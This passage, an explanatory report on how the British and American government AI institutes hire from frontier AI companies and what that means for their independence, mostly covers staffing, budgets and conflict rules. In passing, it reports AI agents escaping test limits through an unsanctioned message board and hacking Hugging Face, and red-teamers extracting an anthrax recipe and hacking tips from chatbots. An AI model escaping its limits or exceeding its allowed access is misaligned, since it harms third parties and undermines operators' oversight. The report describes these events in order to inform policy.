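# Hiring from AI companies to staff government AI institutes, and what it does to their independence

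## What the British and American AI institutes do and why they hire from AI companies

Britain and the United States each have a small government body that tests the most capable AI models. The British one is the AI Security Institute (the UK institute). The American one is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI (the US center), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. Both deal mainly with frontier developers, the few companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Both have hired from those companies, because most people who know such models well learned about them there. Some of the officials who judge the companies' products are therefore former employees of those companies, and people disagree about how this affects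 their judgement.

### Origins and names

The UK institute began in 2023 as the Frontier AI Taskforce. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report, the idea came from a meeting at 10 Downing Street between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak announced the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, at a summit at Bletchley Park. The Biden administration announced an American institute of the same name, within NIST, that same month.

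Both institutes have dropped "safety" from their names. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then Britain's science secretary, announced that the British institute would become the AI Security Institute. In a letter ten days later, Kyle (2025) linked the new name to risks with security implications: chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

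The change from CAISI to CAISSI is harder to date. In September 2026 President Trump issued an order renaming AI "super intelligence", which Leong (2026) reported at the end of that month in *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence*. Officials have taken the order seriously. *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?* (Hendrix, 2026) describes the homeland security secretary correcting a reporter's use of "AI" during a briefing on a nationwide grounding of flights. The center's new name makes the same substitution, so the order is very probably the cause. An Associated Press story of 8 November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), gives CAISI as the name "until recently", which suggests that it changed in the preceding weeks.

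The UK institute has kept its second name but is moving within government. Ministers said in July 2026 that it would become part of the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, according to Computer Weekly, but the institute's website still places it in the science department.

### Testing, research and advice

The UK institute is best known for testing models, often before their release. Some of this is red-teaming, in which staff attack a model as a criminal or a hostile state might. In the report that The Star reprinted, four specialists try to make a chatbot explain how to produce anthrax. It refuses when they ask directly, so they run an algorithm that sends it thousands of automated prompts, and eventually it produces a list of materials and a recipe. The same red team took about six hours to get hacking tips from what was then OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model. Staff pass such findings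 to the company, which tries to fix the fault and reports back. Other tests measure what models are capable of. In spring 2026 the institute had models from Anthropic and OpenAI attempt a 32-step attack on a corporate network, and found that they could complete it much faster than a skilled human hacker, who would need about 20 hours.

Besides running tests, the AI Security Institute has a research programme. The topics listed on its website include alignment (whether AI systems behave as intended), control (how to oversee a system that may not) and autonomy (whether models can copy themselves or evade attempts to control them). The institute also gives away its testing software, Inspect. Several other national institutes and independent evaluators already use it, according to *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). By June 2026, the institute's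 grants for alignment research totalled over £27 million across more than 60 teams, according to its job advert *Director AISI*.

Much of this research concerns loss of control, in which AI systems act against their operators' wishes and people cannot reliably correct or stop them. Official language is less precise. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Narayan (2026), a minister in the science department, answered a parliamentary question about how the department defined the term. Narayan referred to models "behaving in unintended or unforeseen ways" and said that many experts take seriously the possibility of this leading to loss of control.

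In July 2026, for example, several OpenAI agents, which are AI systems that work through a task on their own, escaped the limits of a test by communicating through an unsanctioned message board. They then hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked ministers about the incident in a letter, the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). The incident clearly meets the first half of the definition. Such an incident would become a catastrophe if it also met the second half, in which people can no longer stop the system. Three days after the letter, Narayan told Parliament in *Artificial intelligence update* (2026) that OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK institute itself had all reported cases over the summer in which agents took consequential actions that their operators had not intended.

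The institute also advises ministers, and its advice reaches the prime minister, Andy Burnham. On 30 November 2026 he warned a parliamentary committee that AI could advance faster than human control. The institute's assessment was unflattering to frontier developers. According to *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026), the institute judged that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems.

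The US center's mandate, set out in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, is to reach voluntary agreements with developers and to lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security. The evaluations focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, a list that does not include loss of control. In June 2026, CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* reported new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that cover tests before and after release.

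But the center is also supposed to help the industry it tests. Under its mandate, it is industry's main point of contact in government and is asked to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. Slides that NIST (2026) presented in March list supporting AI adoption across the American economy first among the center's focus areas. The center's staff, whatever their previous jobs, therefore work for a body whose instructions include promoting the companies' products.

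### What neither body can do

Neither institute is a regulator. The UK institute cannot block a release or fine a company, and it has no legal right to see a model, so it depends on access that companies grant voluntarily and could withdraw. In 2024, according to Computer Weekly, the Commons science committee raised concerns about reports that the institute had failed to get some models for testing before release, despite what developers had agreed at Bletchley Park.

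A more serious interruption came in September 2026, when the White House asked frontier developers to withhold new models from the UK institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews. Cavanaugh and Camilleri recount that access returned after 17 days. An institute staffed entirely by career civil servants would have been just as exposed to such a request.

Even if an institute had full access, finding a danger would not ensure that anyone acted on it. In November 2026 the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee noted in *Guardrails for growth* that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when the public assessment of a model differs from the company's own. Nor does it guarantee that companies will disclose incidents.

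Accounts differ on how much the UK's AI Security Institute learns about how companies build their models. The New York Times reported that the institute's researchers receive no information about how the top models are trained, while the institute claims "privileged access" to companies' "development approaches". Both could be true if companies discuss their safeguards and plans but withhold their training methods. In that case, a recruit who has worked on training at a frontier developer would bring general knowledge of training that the institute cannot get by asking companies.

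### Money and size

Published figures for the UK institute's budget vary because they cover different periods. The institute gives its budget as £66 million per financial year. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported £240 million for it in the June 2025 settlement, which set departments' budgets for several years ahead. The New York Times gives £360 million without stating a period, but that is more than five times the institute's yearly figure, so it cannot be an annual budget.

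The US center gets $10 million a year. ABC News puts that at about one-eighth of the British institute's annual budget, which implies a British budget of roughly $80 million, or £60 million at the exchange rate the New York Times used. This is close to the institute's own number. Britain therefore spends eight or nine times as much a year as the United States, where most of the leading developers are based.

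The New York Times reported in May 2026 that the UK institute had roughly 100 employees. A month later, the advert for a director described an organisation of about 200 people, more than 100 of them technical staff, so the lower figure probably includes only researchers and engineers. The Associated Press calls the US center "tiny", which is consistent with its budget of $10 million a year.

### Why the skill sits in companies

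A person has to work with a frontier model from the inside to learn how it behaves during training or how its safeguards fail. That takes computing power that few organisations can buy. Computer Weekly reported that the Liberal Democrat peer Mike Dixon, in a debate on the British government's technology spending, put the leading global companies' spending at about £500 billion for the year. The UK institute has priority access to public computing programmes worth over £1.5 billion. This is a lot for a public research body, and enough for serious experiments on existing models, but people who have built a frontier model have almost always done it at a company.

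In 2024 the British science department asked the Civil Service Commission, which polices fair hiring, to let the institute bypass the usual open competition, arguing in part that the necessary skills did not exist across government. The Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes candidates who are among the most heavily recruited in their fields and expect to start work about a week after applying. The Commission agreed to a pilot that let the institute appoint a small number of people under set conditions, including technical and behavioural interviews, and later expanded it. In return, the Commission monitors the appointments and publishes the more senior ones.

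Ordinary civil service practice can also screen out the people the institute wants. Peter Wallich, a former adviser there, told GovInsider in *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* that name-blind recruitment and standardised panels can make niche technical talent harder to spot. He added that security clearance can keep experts who have not lived in Britain for long out of classified discussions.

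Most offers for research posts at the AI Security Institute fall between £65,000 and £145,000, according to its adverts. The institute sets these salaries outside the government's usual pay framework for digital staff. The usual ceiling is £145,000, about $195,000, for everyone except senior leaders, who can earn more; the director's post carried a range of £100,000 to £162,500. Many recruits gave up multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies to join, the New York Times found. A $2 million package spread over four years would pay $500,000 a year, more than two and a half times the institute's usual ceiling.

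People who accept such a pay cut are presumably not there for the money, which counts in their favour. But some of them described the job to the New York Times as a "tour of duty", which suggests they see it as temporary, and the AI companies are an obvious place to go next.

### The independence paradox

Institutes like these are independent if they can reach and state judgements that ministers or the companies under review would not welcome. They need expertise and access to form those judgements, and permission to publish them or at least a minister who will listen. The UK institute shares much of its research only with certain government agencies and companies.

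Government institutes that hire from AI companies face the independence paradox. They need company-trained experts to judge the companies without relying on them, but those experts may bring company ties and assumptions with them. Refusing to hire them does not fully solve the problem, because officials who cannot check a developer's claims have to take them on trust.

The standard term for the danger is regulatory capture, in which a public body comes to serve the industry it is meant to oversee. The term fits the two institutes loosely, because neither sets rules or grants licences. A company could still get from them a lenient test result, silence about a bad one, or advice to ministers that no new law is necessary.

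Four things could produce that outcome, and they call for different remedies. The simplest is money, because an official who owns shares in a developer gains when it does well. The remedies are to sell the shares (divestment) or to stand aside from decisions that affect the company (recusal). The UK institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, sold a stake in Anthropic after joining.

Future jobs are harder to deal with, because an official with no stake in a company may still hope to work there. Such moves are part of the revolving door, the movement of people between an industry and the public bodies that oversee it. In the letter to ministers, Onwurah also objected to a move of this kind by Matt Clifford, once the prime minister's AI adviser, who had taken a lobbying role at Anthropic while intending to remain chair of a public research funder. Governments can impose a cooling-off period, which bars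 former officials from certain jobs or lobbying for a time, but a long one may put off the specialists they are trying to recruit.

Neither rule addresses shared assumptions about what is risky, normal or feasible, which people acquire at a company and keep without any financial motive. These assumptions could make an official too easily satisfied by a company's safety testing. They could also make an official harder to satisfy, since many people at frontier developers are deeply worried about loss of control and may bring that worry into government.

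Political control comes from government rather than from AI companies. Two former government officials told the Associated Press that officials at the US center were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. The center has also stopped publishing its research on how safely models perform, though NIST is taking comments on the center's draft guidance until February 2027. Critics fear that the White House could mute findings in deference to the technology industry. If that happened, the result would look the same as capture by company alumni, even if nobody at the center had ever worked for a developer.

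## Who has worked at the two institutes and where they came from

Only two of the six people known to have led the US center or its technical work had ever worked for a frontier developer, and one of those two held the job for only days. The UK institute has relied more steadily on company recruits. People from OpenAI and Google DeepMind have held senior technical posts there since 2023, although all three of its directors came from government.

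The table below covers chairs, directors and heads of research, technology, safety or strategy, as well as Xander Davies, who leads the British red team. It does not include whoever ran the American body between February 2025 and April 2026.

| Body | Person | Post and dates | Employer before joining | Next employer, or position now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Ian Hogarth | Chair since 2023 | Technology investor and entrepreneur | In post |
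| UK | Oliver Ilott | Founding director, to September 2025 | Civil service | Science department |
| UK | Adam Beaumont | Interim director, September 2025 to August 2026 | GCHQ | GCHQ |
| UK | Henry de Zoete | Director since August 2026 | Government adviser | In post |
| UK | Nate Burnikell | Head of safety in the 2023 taskforce; chief strategy officer since August 2026 | Civil service | In post |
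| UK | Jade Leung | Chief technology officer from October 2023; now vice-chair | OpenAI | In post |
| UK | Geoffrey Irving | Research director from April 2024, then chief scientist, to 2026 | Google DeepMind | Founding a research nonprofit |
| UK | Chris Summerfield | Joined in early 2024; research director | University of Oxford | In post |
| UK | Yarin Gal | Former research director | University professor | Adviser to the red team |
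| UK | Pawan Mudigonda | Research director, in post by November 2026 | Google DeepMind | In post |
| UK | Xander Davies | Red-team lead | Not known | In post when last advertised |
| US | Elizabeth Kelly | Director, February 2024 to February 2025 | White House | Anthropic |
| US | Elham Tabassi | Chief technology officer from February 2024 | NIST | Not known |
| US | Paul Christiano | Head of AI safety from April 2024; later senior technical adviser | Alignment Research Center; OpenAI until 2021 | Joined the OpenAI Foundation board while still an adviser |
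| US | Collin Burns | Director for a few days in April 2026 | Anthropic | Not known |
| US | Chris Fall | Director, April to July 2026 | MITRE | Not known |
| US | Arvind Raman | Acting director since July 2026 | Purdue University | In post; also heads NIST |

### The UK institute's directors

Oliver Ilott, the founding director, left for a promotion within government, becoming interim director general for AI at the science department. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* identified his successor as Adam Beaumont, who had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Beaumont had held government jobs since 2007. According to his official biography, *Adam Beaumont*, he has run an AI research lab and led the response to major terrorist incidents. He is the only leader of either institute known to have come from an intelligence agency. His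 career shows that government can train some of its own AI specialists, though GCHQ does not build frontier models.

Beaumont went back to GCHQ in August 2026. His replacement, Henry de Zoete, is harder to classify because he is a technology founder who has also spent much of his career close to ministers. His start-up, Look After My Bills, went through the Y Combinator programme in 2018, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team*. Trendall (2026), in *Ex-Sunak adviser appointed to DSIT civil service role*, writes that he was a special adviser to Michael Gove, then education secretary, from 2010 to 2013, and later digital director of Vote Leave, the campaign to take Britain out of the European Union.

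De Zoete also helped to create the body he now runs. According to the Oxford Martin School's *Henry de Zoete*, he was the prime minister's AI adviser until July 2024 and in that role led work on the Bletchley Park summit and on setting up the institute. He then became a visiting fellow at Oxford's AI governance programme, and in March 2026 he returned to government as a part-time adviser on AI and investment. Nothing in this record suggests that he has worked for a frontier developer, but it includes a lot of work for politicians, which bears on his independence from ministers.

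Nate Burnikell, the chief strategy officer, had been there from the start, although UKTN presented him as another new arrival in August. His government biography, *Nate Burnikell*, describes a civil service career that began with an internship scheme and the Fast Stream graduate programme, then included the Covid-19 taskforce and the scheme that housed Ukrainian refugees. He was head of safety in the 2023 AI taskforce. Later, as deputy director of the research unit, he set research strategy and led the technical research and evaluation teams. So a career official with no evident background in AI companies managed the people who test the models, including any who came from those companies.

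### The UK institute's technical leaders

Company experience is concentrated in the technical posts. Jade Leung became governance lead at OpenAI in June 2022 and left to become the institute's chief technology officer in October 2023, according to BusinessCloud. Before OpenAI, she helped found GovAI, an AI governance research group at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, according to GovAI's *Jade Leung*. In August 2025 she also became AI adviser to Keir Starmer, then prime minister, and split her time between Downing Street and the institute, according to *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser* (Markson, 2025).

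She has since changed posts again. In May 2026 The Star still called her chief technology officer. By late November the AI Security Institute's *About* page listed her as vice-chair and as a security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, and described her time as the prime minister's adviser in the past tense. The page lists nobody as chief technology officer.

Geoffrey Irving had the longest company career of the British group. He had worked at Google Brain, Google's older AI division, then spent two years on OpenAI's technical staff, and was a safety researcher at Google DeepMind when the institute recruited him, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Institute recruits Google DeepMind researcher*. He accepted the job in December 2023 and started in April 2024. In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving writes that about 80% of his technical advice at first concerned safety cases, which are structured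 arguments that a system is safe enough to use. By the end, about 80% of it was spread across most of the research teams, with a focus on catastrophic risk, so a recruit from a developer advised on a large part of the institute's research.

Irving announced in May 2026 that he was leaving for family reasons, to move back to California and found a nonprofit for alignment research. The institute's website now lists him as its former chief scientist, but he said he would stay on as an adviser.

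Pawan Mudigonda, one of the two current research directors, also came from DeepMind, where he was a research scientist and worked on AlphaEvolve, a system that uses language models to discover and improve algorithms. The other, Chris Summerfield, still leads a laboratory at Oxford that studies how people process information. Yarin Gal, also a professor, is a former research director.

An institute job advert, *Sub Team Lead*, names Xander Davies as the leader of the red team, advised by Irving and Gal, but does not mention an earlier employer. Davies is therefore in the table but not in the count below.

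### The US center under Biden

Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the American institute, was a lawyer and economic policy adviser. NIST's *Elizabeth Kelly* (2024) lists jobs at the Obama White House, the financial start-up United Income, Capital One, the bank that bought it, and then President Biden's National Economic Council, where she worked on financial regulation and technology policy. She had not worked for a frontier developer. During her year in charge, the institute reached the agreements that let it test OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before release, according to Insurance Journal's *AI Safety Institute Director Leaves Role* (2025).

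The institute's first technical leader came from its parent agency, NIST. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, announced Elham Tabassi as chief technology officer alongside Kelly in February 2024. Tabassi had been associate director for emerging technologies in NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, and NIST (2024) also described her as the agency's chief AI adviser. TIME reported that she would lead the new institute's technical programmes while Kelly managed it. NIST mainly works on measurement and standards, so an official from there brings experience in designing tests, but not necessarily in building the kind of model being tested.

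Two months later Raimondo added Paul Christiano as head of AI safety. Unlike Tabassi, a career official, he had worked at an AI company. According to NIST's *Paul Christiano* (2024), he had run the language model alignment team at OpenAI and pioneered reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's judgements of its answers. He also founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and started a frontier model evaluation project that became part of METR, an independent evaluator. His job at NIST was to design and run tests of frontier models for capabilities relevant to national security.

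Christiano left OpenAI in 2021, three years before joining the government. He counts as coming from a frontier developer if all his earlier jobs are considered, but not if only the most recent one, at his nonprofit, is. Leaving OpenAI out would be misleading, because his work on training language models is a large part of why NIST would have wanted him.

Raimondo appointed four other people at the same time as Christiano. *New Leadership Team Announced for U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Werner, 2024) gives their roles: Mark Latonero headed international engagement, Rob Reich was a senior adviser, Mara Campbell was both chief of staff and acting chief operating officer, and Adam Russell was chief vision officer. None of them ran the institute or its testing, so the count excludes them.

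### The US center under Trump

The center has had three leaders since April 2026. One of them, Collin Burns, had been a member of technical staff at Anthropic since December 2024, according to his LinkedIn profile, which MeriTalk cited. The White House had him removed within days, reportedly after learning of that job.

His successor, Chris Fall, had spent most of his career around government science. Fall had directed the Energy Department's Office of Science in the first Trump administration, and before that held senior posts at the Office of Naval Research and the White House science office. He came to the center after almost four years as a vice-president at MITRE, a nonprofit that does technology research. He resigned in July. A Commerce Department official told Axios' *Scoop* that his appointment was always meant to be temporary.

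Arvind Raman has been acting director since then. He is a mechanical engineer and former dean of engineering at Purdue University, and directing NIST is his first federal job, according to ANSI's *Senate Confirms Arvind Raman as NIST Director* (2026). He took on the center only three weeks after being sworn in at NIST. In July the Commerce Department said it expected to announce a permanent director for the center within weeks, but in November ABC News reported that there still was none.

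Little is public about the people who work under him. NIST slides from March list Andrew Kane as the center's chief of staff. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relaying a report by The Information, said three senior officials were to move to the White House but did not name them. Without their names, it is not possible to say whether they came from companies, universities or the civil service.

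NIST's career staff matter more to the center than one would guess from its list of leaders. The center's mandate includes working with other parts of NIST on guidelines and standards. NIST also has a separate AI programme, with its own research, testing and guidelines, in the Information Technology Laboratory, where Tabassi worked. An American evaluation can therefore draw on permanent officials who do not appear in any announcement about the center.

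### The count by background

The next table counts each leader once, by the main job they held just before joining. It counts De Zoete, like Kelly, as a political adviser because his civil service post was part-time and only months old.

| Main job before joining | UK institute | US center |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | 3 (Irving, Leung, Mudigonda) | 1 (Burns) |
| Intelligence agency | 1 (Beaumont) | 0 |
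| University | 2 (Gal, Summerfield) | 1 (Raman) |
| Civil service | 2 (Burnikell, Ilott) | 1 (Tabassi) |
| Political adviser | 1 (de Zoete) | 1 (Kelly) |
| Investor | 1 (Hogarth) | 0 |
| Nonprofit research body | 0 | 2 (Christiano, Fall) |
| **Total** | **10** | **6** |

Recruits from AI companies are a minority of the leaders at both institutes. Three of the ten British leaders came directly from a frontier developer, as did one of the six Americans. If earlier jobs are included, the American figure rises to two with the addition of Christiano, while the British figure stays at three, according to the published biographies. One appointment would change the British share by ten percentage points and the American share by about seventeen, so the difference between 30% and 33% is not meaningful.

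These people differ much more in how long they stayed and which jobs they held. Leung has held senior posts at the UK institute for over three years, and Irving was there for about two. With Mudigonda's arrival, the institute kept some DeepMind experience after Irving left. Two of the six leaders listed on the institute's website today came directly from frontier developers.

In the United States, Burns had no time to influence anything. That leaves Christiano, who has served under both Biden and Trump. But the OpenAI Foundation says that when he joined its board, he agreed to stand aside from all matters related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. NIST had hired him to design evaluations. As a result, no publicly named leader of the US center both has experience at a frontier developer and is free to work on its model tests. Staff whose names are not public may well meet both conditions.

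The count therefore supports a fairly narrow contrast. Britain has kept people with company experience in charge of technical work, under directors from government. The United States has had one such person in a lasting senior role and has otherwise relied on officials, academics and people from nonprofits. Company alumni do not dominate the leadership of either institute.

### Different jobs at a company

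Leung and Irving did different work at AI labs and would bring different things to government, although people like them are usually described as "from a lab."

Irving and Christiano were safety researchers who worked on getting models to behave as intended, so they would know from experience where the methods fail. Leung worked on governance, meaning how a company and governments should manage the technology. A governance lead knows how a developer makes decisions and deals with officials, which is useful to a body that relies on voluntary access, but the job does not require training a model. Mudigonda's work on AlphaEvolve was about making AI systems more capable. Someone with that background is probably the best judge of how fast capabilities could improve, but may have had less reason than Irving to think about safeguards. Burns's title, "member of technical staff", can cover either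 safety or capabilities research.

Ian Hogarth belongs in none of these groups because his link to Anthropic was a stake he has since sold. An investor may have a stronger financial interest in a company than a former employee does, but know much less about how its models work. Counting Hogarth among the company alumni would raise the British total to four in ten, but it would mix people who were trained at the companies with someone who had invested in one.

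### Where the leaders went next

None of the British leaders in the table has left for a frontier developer so far. Irving is going to a nonprofit, Beaumont to GCHQ and Ilott to the science department. Brigit Goebelbecker, a senior strategy official, did not leave for a frontier developer either. The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity, chose her as its chief executive from October 2026, according to its *CAIF Appoints First CEO*.

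Both American leaders whose next roles are known went to organisations tied to frontier developers. Kelly, who had not worked for such an organisation before government, is now head of beneficial deployments at Anthropic, according to Concordia's *Elizabeth Kelly*. Christiano has joined the charity that controls OpenAI and owns a significant stake in it, and he is a non-voting observer on the company's board. The announcement of his role is undated but calls him a senior adviser at "CAISI", so it probably came before the center changed its name this autumn.

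Two people are too few to establish a pattern, and it is not known where Tabassi, Burns and Fall went. Still, a count of previous employers would miss Kelly's tie to Anthropic, because she had no AI company background when she was appointed and formed the tie afterwards.

### Technical staff below the leadership

Neither institute publishes how many of its technical staff came from frontier developers. The British one says only that its "100+ technical staff" have experience from leading industry, academic and nonprofit labs, which could be true whether ten or ninety of them came from companies. The Star's report describes the institute as "staffed by alumni from OpenAI and Google", which fits several of its leaders but is not based on any published count of the staff.

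Early recruitment news does not help much either. The AI Security Institute's *Third progress report* announced leaders from DeepMind and Oxford and 23 new researchers. In February 2024, UKTN reported that the institute had 24 researchers and planned to triple that number by the end of the year. The technical staff now number more than 100, so at least three-quarters of them must have arrived later, assuming that the two figures cover the same kinds of job. The early hires' backgrounds may therefore not be typical of the current staff.

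The AI Security Institute can hire people of almost any nationality for technical posts and sponsor their visas, while other staff must meet the civil service's nationality rules, according to its *Careers* page. Candidates for technical jobs take one or two skills assessments, such as a coding test, and have two to four interviews. This process is open to both researchers from Californian companies and people who have just finished a doctorate. The roughly 100 staff outside the technical teams include people from Downing Street, the national security agencies, start-ups and large companies. Even if all the technical staff had come from AI companies, they would make up only about half of the organisation.

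No headcount is available for the US center, but its budget sets a rough limit. If each employee cost $200,000 a year and the center spent money on nothing else, $10 million would pay for 50 people. Spending on computing and contractors would lower that number, and staff lent by the rest of NIST would raise it. ABC News reports that the center has lost staff but doesn't say how many or from which teams.

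Biographies would not settle the question even if both institutes published one for every employee. Official profiles are partly recruitment material, so an institute has more reason to mention a job at DeepMind than a less impressive job elsewhere. Profiles also rarely show whether a person still owns shares in a former employer, has an offer to return, or left because of a disagreement over safety. Two people whose profiles describe their time at OpenAI identically could have opposite views of the company.

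Each institute could easily publish better figures: the number of technical staff whose last employer was a frontier developer, the number who had ever worked for one, and how many in each group evaluate their former employer's models. The last figure matters most for independence, because a former DeepMind researcher who tests Anthropic's models has a different conflict from one who tests Google's. The institutes could publish it without naming anyone, which would protect staff in sensitive security work.

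## The argument that company ties weaken official judgement

Critics of hiring from frontier developers argue that officials with ties to a company are more likely to give it the benefit of the doubt, often without noticing. Their argument does not depend on anyone being corrupt. Testing a model involves many small choices, such as how long to spend attacking it, which failures count as serious, whether to accept the company's word that it has fixed a fault, and how to phrase the summary for ministers. An official who gives the company the benefit of the doubt each time could produce a lenient report without writing anything false.

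People who disagree about regulation can share this worry. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) opposes a central AI regulator partly because companies could capture it, and adds that capture "need not be a corrupt" process. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes how policymakers who know they lack expertise can innocently turn to experts at the dominant technology companies, which have their own interests in the outcome.

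Both papers concern companies that advise government from outside. A former employee who joins an institute no longer takes orders from the company, which is an improvement. But the recruit may still own shares in it, hope to work there again, or see the problem as its staff do.

### Critics of the institutes themselves

Some of the earliest criticism concerned money. Just before the Bletchley Park summit, The Citizens' *Cronyism AI Summit Edition 1* (2023) asked why a private investor with Google money and links to DeepMind's co-founders had joined a taskforce responsible for overseeing AI. Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2023) raised a similar point about Yoshua Bengio, a leading Canadian researcher on the taskforce. Google had given $10 million since 2016 to Mila, the research centre he founded. But he has become one of the best-known advocates of strict controls on advanced AI, so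 a funding tie can be a poor guide to what someone will say.

More recent critics have focused more on what the UK institute works on than on who works there. The *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* (2025), issued when the UK institute changed its name, criticised the institute's partnership with a Ministry of Defence laboratory and noted that major AI companies had just announced plans to bring their models into national security work. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that the change from "safety" to "security" took civil society's concerns out of the institute's scope. But it rates the institute's accountability as adequate, because its published reports and free testing software offer more transparency than any voluntary scheme. Taylor's *The UK's AI Security Institute* (October 2026) asked whether the institute was still fit for purpose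 as calls for regulation grew.

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) warns that private evaluators who rely on the goodwill of a few companies are exposed to "industry and ideological capture". It sees an early sign of this in evaluators increasingly being described as "embedded" assessors who work inside the companies. The UK institute is outside the companies, but it also needs their goodwill to get access.

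There is no public case of a former company employee softening a finding at either institute. The argument therefore depends on the expected effects of incentives and habits of thought, and on how well rules can control them.

### Shares and other money

Frontier developers usually pay their staff partly in shares, which staff can often keep after they leave. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which proposes outside audits of developers, notes that many experts own equity in the companies. A government finding that a company's newest model is dangerous could delay its release or worry investors, so an official who holds shares in the company has a personal reason to hope the test goes well.

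The sums can be very large. According to The Star, Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the beginning of 2023 and, as of May 2026, could soon be worth $900 billion. At that valuation, a hypothetical £100,000 stake from early 2023 would be worth 225 times as much, or £22.5 million, ignoring exchange rates.

A real holder would have less, because each existing share becomes a smaller fraction of the company when it issues new shares to raise money or pay staff. If this dilution had halved the holder's fraction, the stake would be worth £11.25 million, nearly 78 years' pay at the UK institute's usual ceiling of £145,000. A 1% fall in Anthropic's value would then cost the holder £112,500, about nine months' pay at that ceiling, which would be enough to matter to an official who wasn't unusually greedy.

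Ian Hogarth, the UK institute's chair, was an early backer of Anthropic and sold his stake after joining to avoid this conflict. He has not disclosed its size, so outsiders can't work out what the sale cost him. He told the New York Times that he had a mortgage and the decision was not trivial, but that it was right, though "expensive". Collin Burns, who briefly directed the US center, also reportedly sold Anthropic shares. Both sales count against the idea that people who own shares in AI companies join government to protect their investment.

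Owning shares in a company can bias an official against its rivals as well as in its favour. Someone who left Google DeepMind with shares in Alphabet, its parent, might profit if Anthropic's model did badly in a test. Almost anyone with a pension also owns a tiny part of Alphabet and Microsoft through investment funds. It would be unreasonable to make officials sell those holdings, so conflict rules usually treat direct holdings more strictly than indirect ones.

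Selling shares in a private company can also be difficult. They do not trade on an exchange, and the company often decides when holders may sell and to whom. A new official who wants to sell may have to wait for the former employer's permission.

### Agreements not to criticise a former employer

Shares can affect what former employees are free to say. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company, and that those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed. Such a promise would be a serious problem for a government evaluator, because a report that an OpenAI model is unsafe is a criticism of OpenAI.

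Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company had never taken back anyone's earned equity and that he was embarrassed by the clause. Later that month OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their equity. It released them from the promise unless the promise bound both sides and removed the clause from its standard exit paperwork.

Jade Leung had left OpenAI for the UK institute seven months earlier. No public record shows whether she signed such an agreement. If she did, OpenAI's announcement should have freed her from it, unless the agreement was mutual.

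Exit agreements can still restrict people in other ways. A former employee normally keeps a duty to protect trade secrets, so a recruit might know of a weakness in a company's methods and not be free to describe it to colleagues in government. The law limits such restrictions. In Britain, the Employment Rights Act 1996 voids any clause that stops workers from making the whistleblowing disclosures it protects. A Californian law of 2025 forbids frontier developers from using contracts that stop certain safety staff from reporting catastrophic risks to the authorities. These laws are meant for serious wrongdoing or danger, so they are less help to an evaluator who just thinks a former employer's safety tests are weak.

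### The hope of a later job

An official who has sold every share may still expect to look for work in two or three years. Even without an offer from a frontier developer, or a conversation with one, the official can see that a reputation for being difficult might hurt their job prospects. The official is then likely to be more cautious, and may soften a phrase in a public report or be less keen to tell ministers that they should legislate.

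However, the hope of a job at an AI company could also make someone a tougher tester. Frontier developers employ people to break their own models, and an evaluator who finds a flaw the company missed demonstrates that skill. The UK red team shares such findings with the companies, so a career motive might encourage rigorous private testing while discouraging public criticism. Researchers have tried to measure both effects among officials in other industries.

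Elizabeth Kelly's move to Anthropic after she led the American institute is the clearest example of the path that worries critics, although it does not show that she favoured the company while in office. Varnham O'Regan reported in *As Tech Leaders Flatter Trump, Anthropic Takes a Cooler Approach* that the company had hired several former Biden staffers, which annoyed people who worked on AI in the Trump administration. Geoffrey Irving, by contrast, chose a nonprofit, as he announced in *Reflections on AISI*, although he could presumably have returned to a developer.

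British politicians and their advisers have also joined the companies. Rishi Sunak, who set up the UK institute as prime minister, now advises Anthropic and Microsoft, and his former chief of staff, Liam Booth-Smith, runs external affairs at Anthropic. City AM's *Why Westminster’s finest keep ending up on Big Tech’s payroll* argues that the companies are paying for knowledge of government as well as introductions. People like Booth-Smith know how Whitehall handles AI policy and what worries civil servants, and can tell a company how to present itself. A former institute employee would have more specialised knowledge, including which attacks the testers try and what they tend to miss.

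### What experts told a 2024 study

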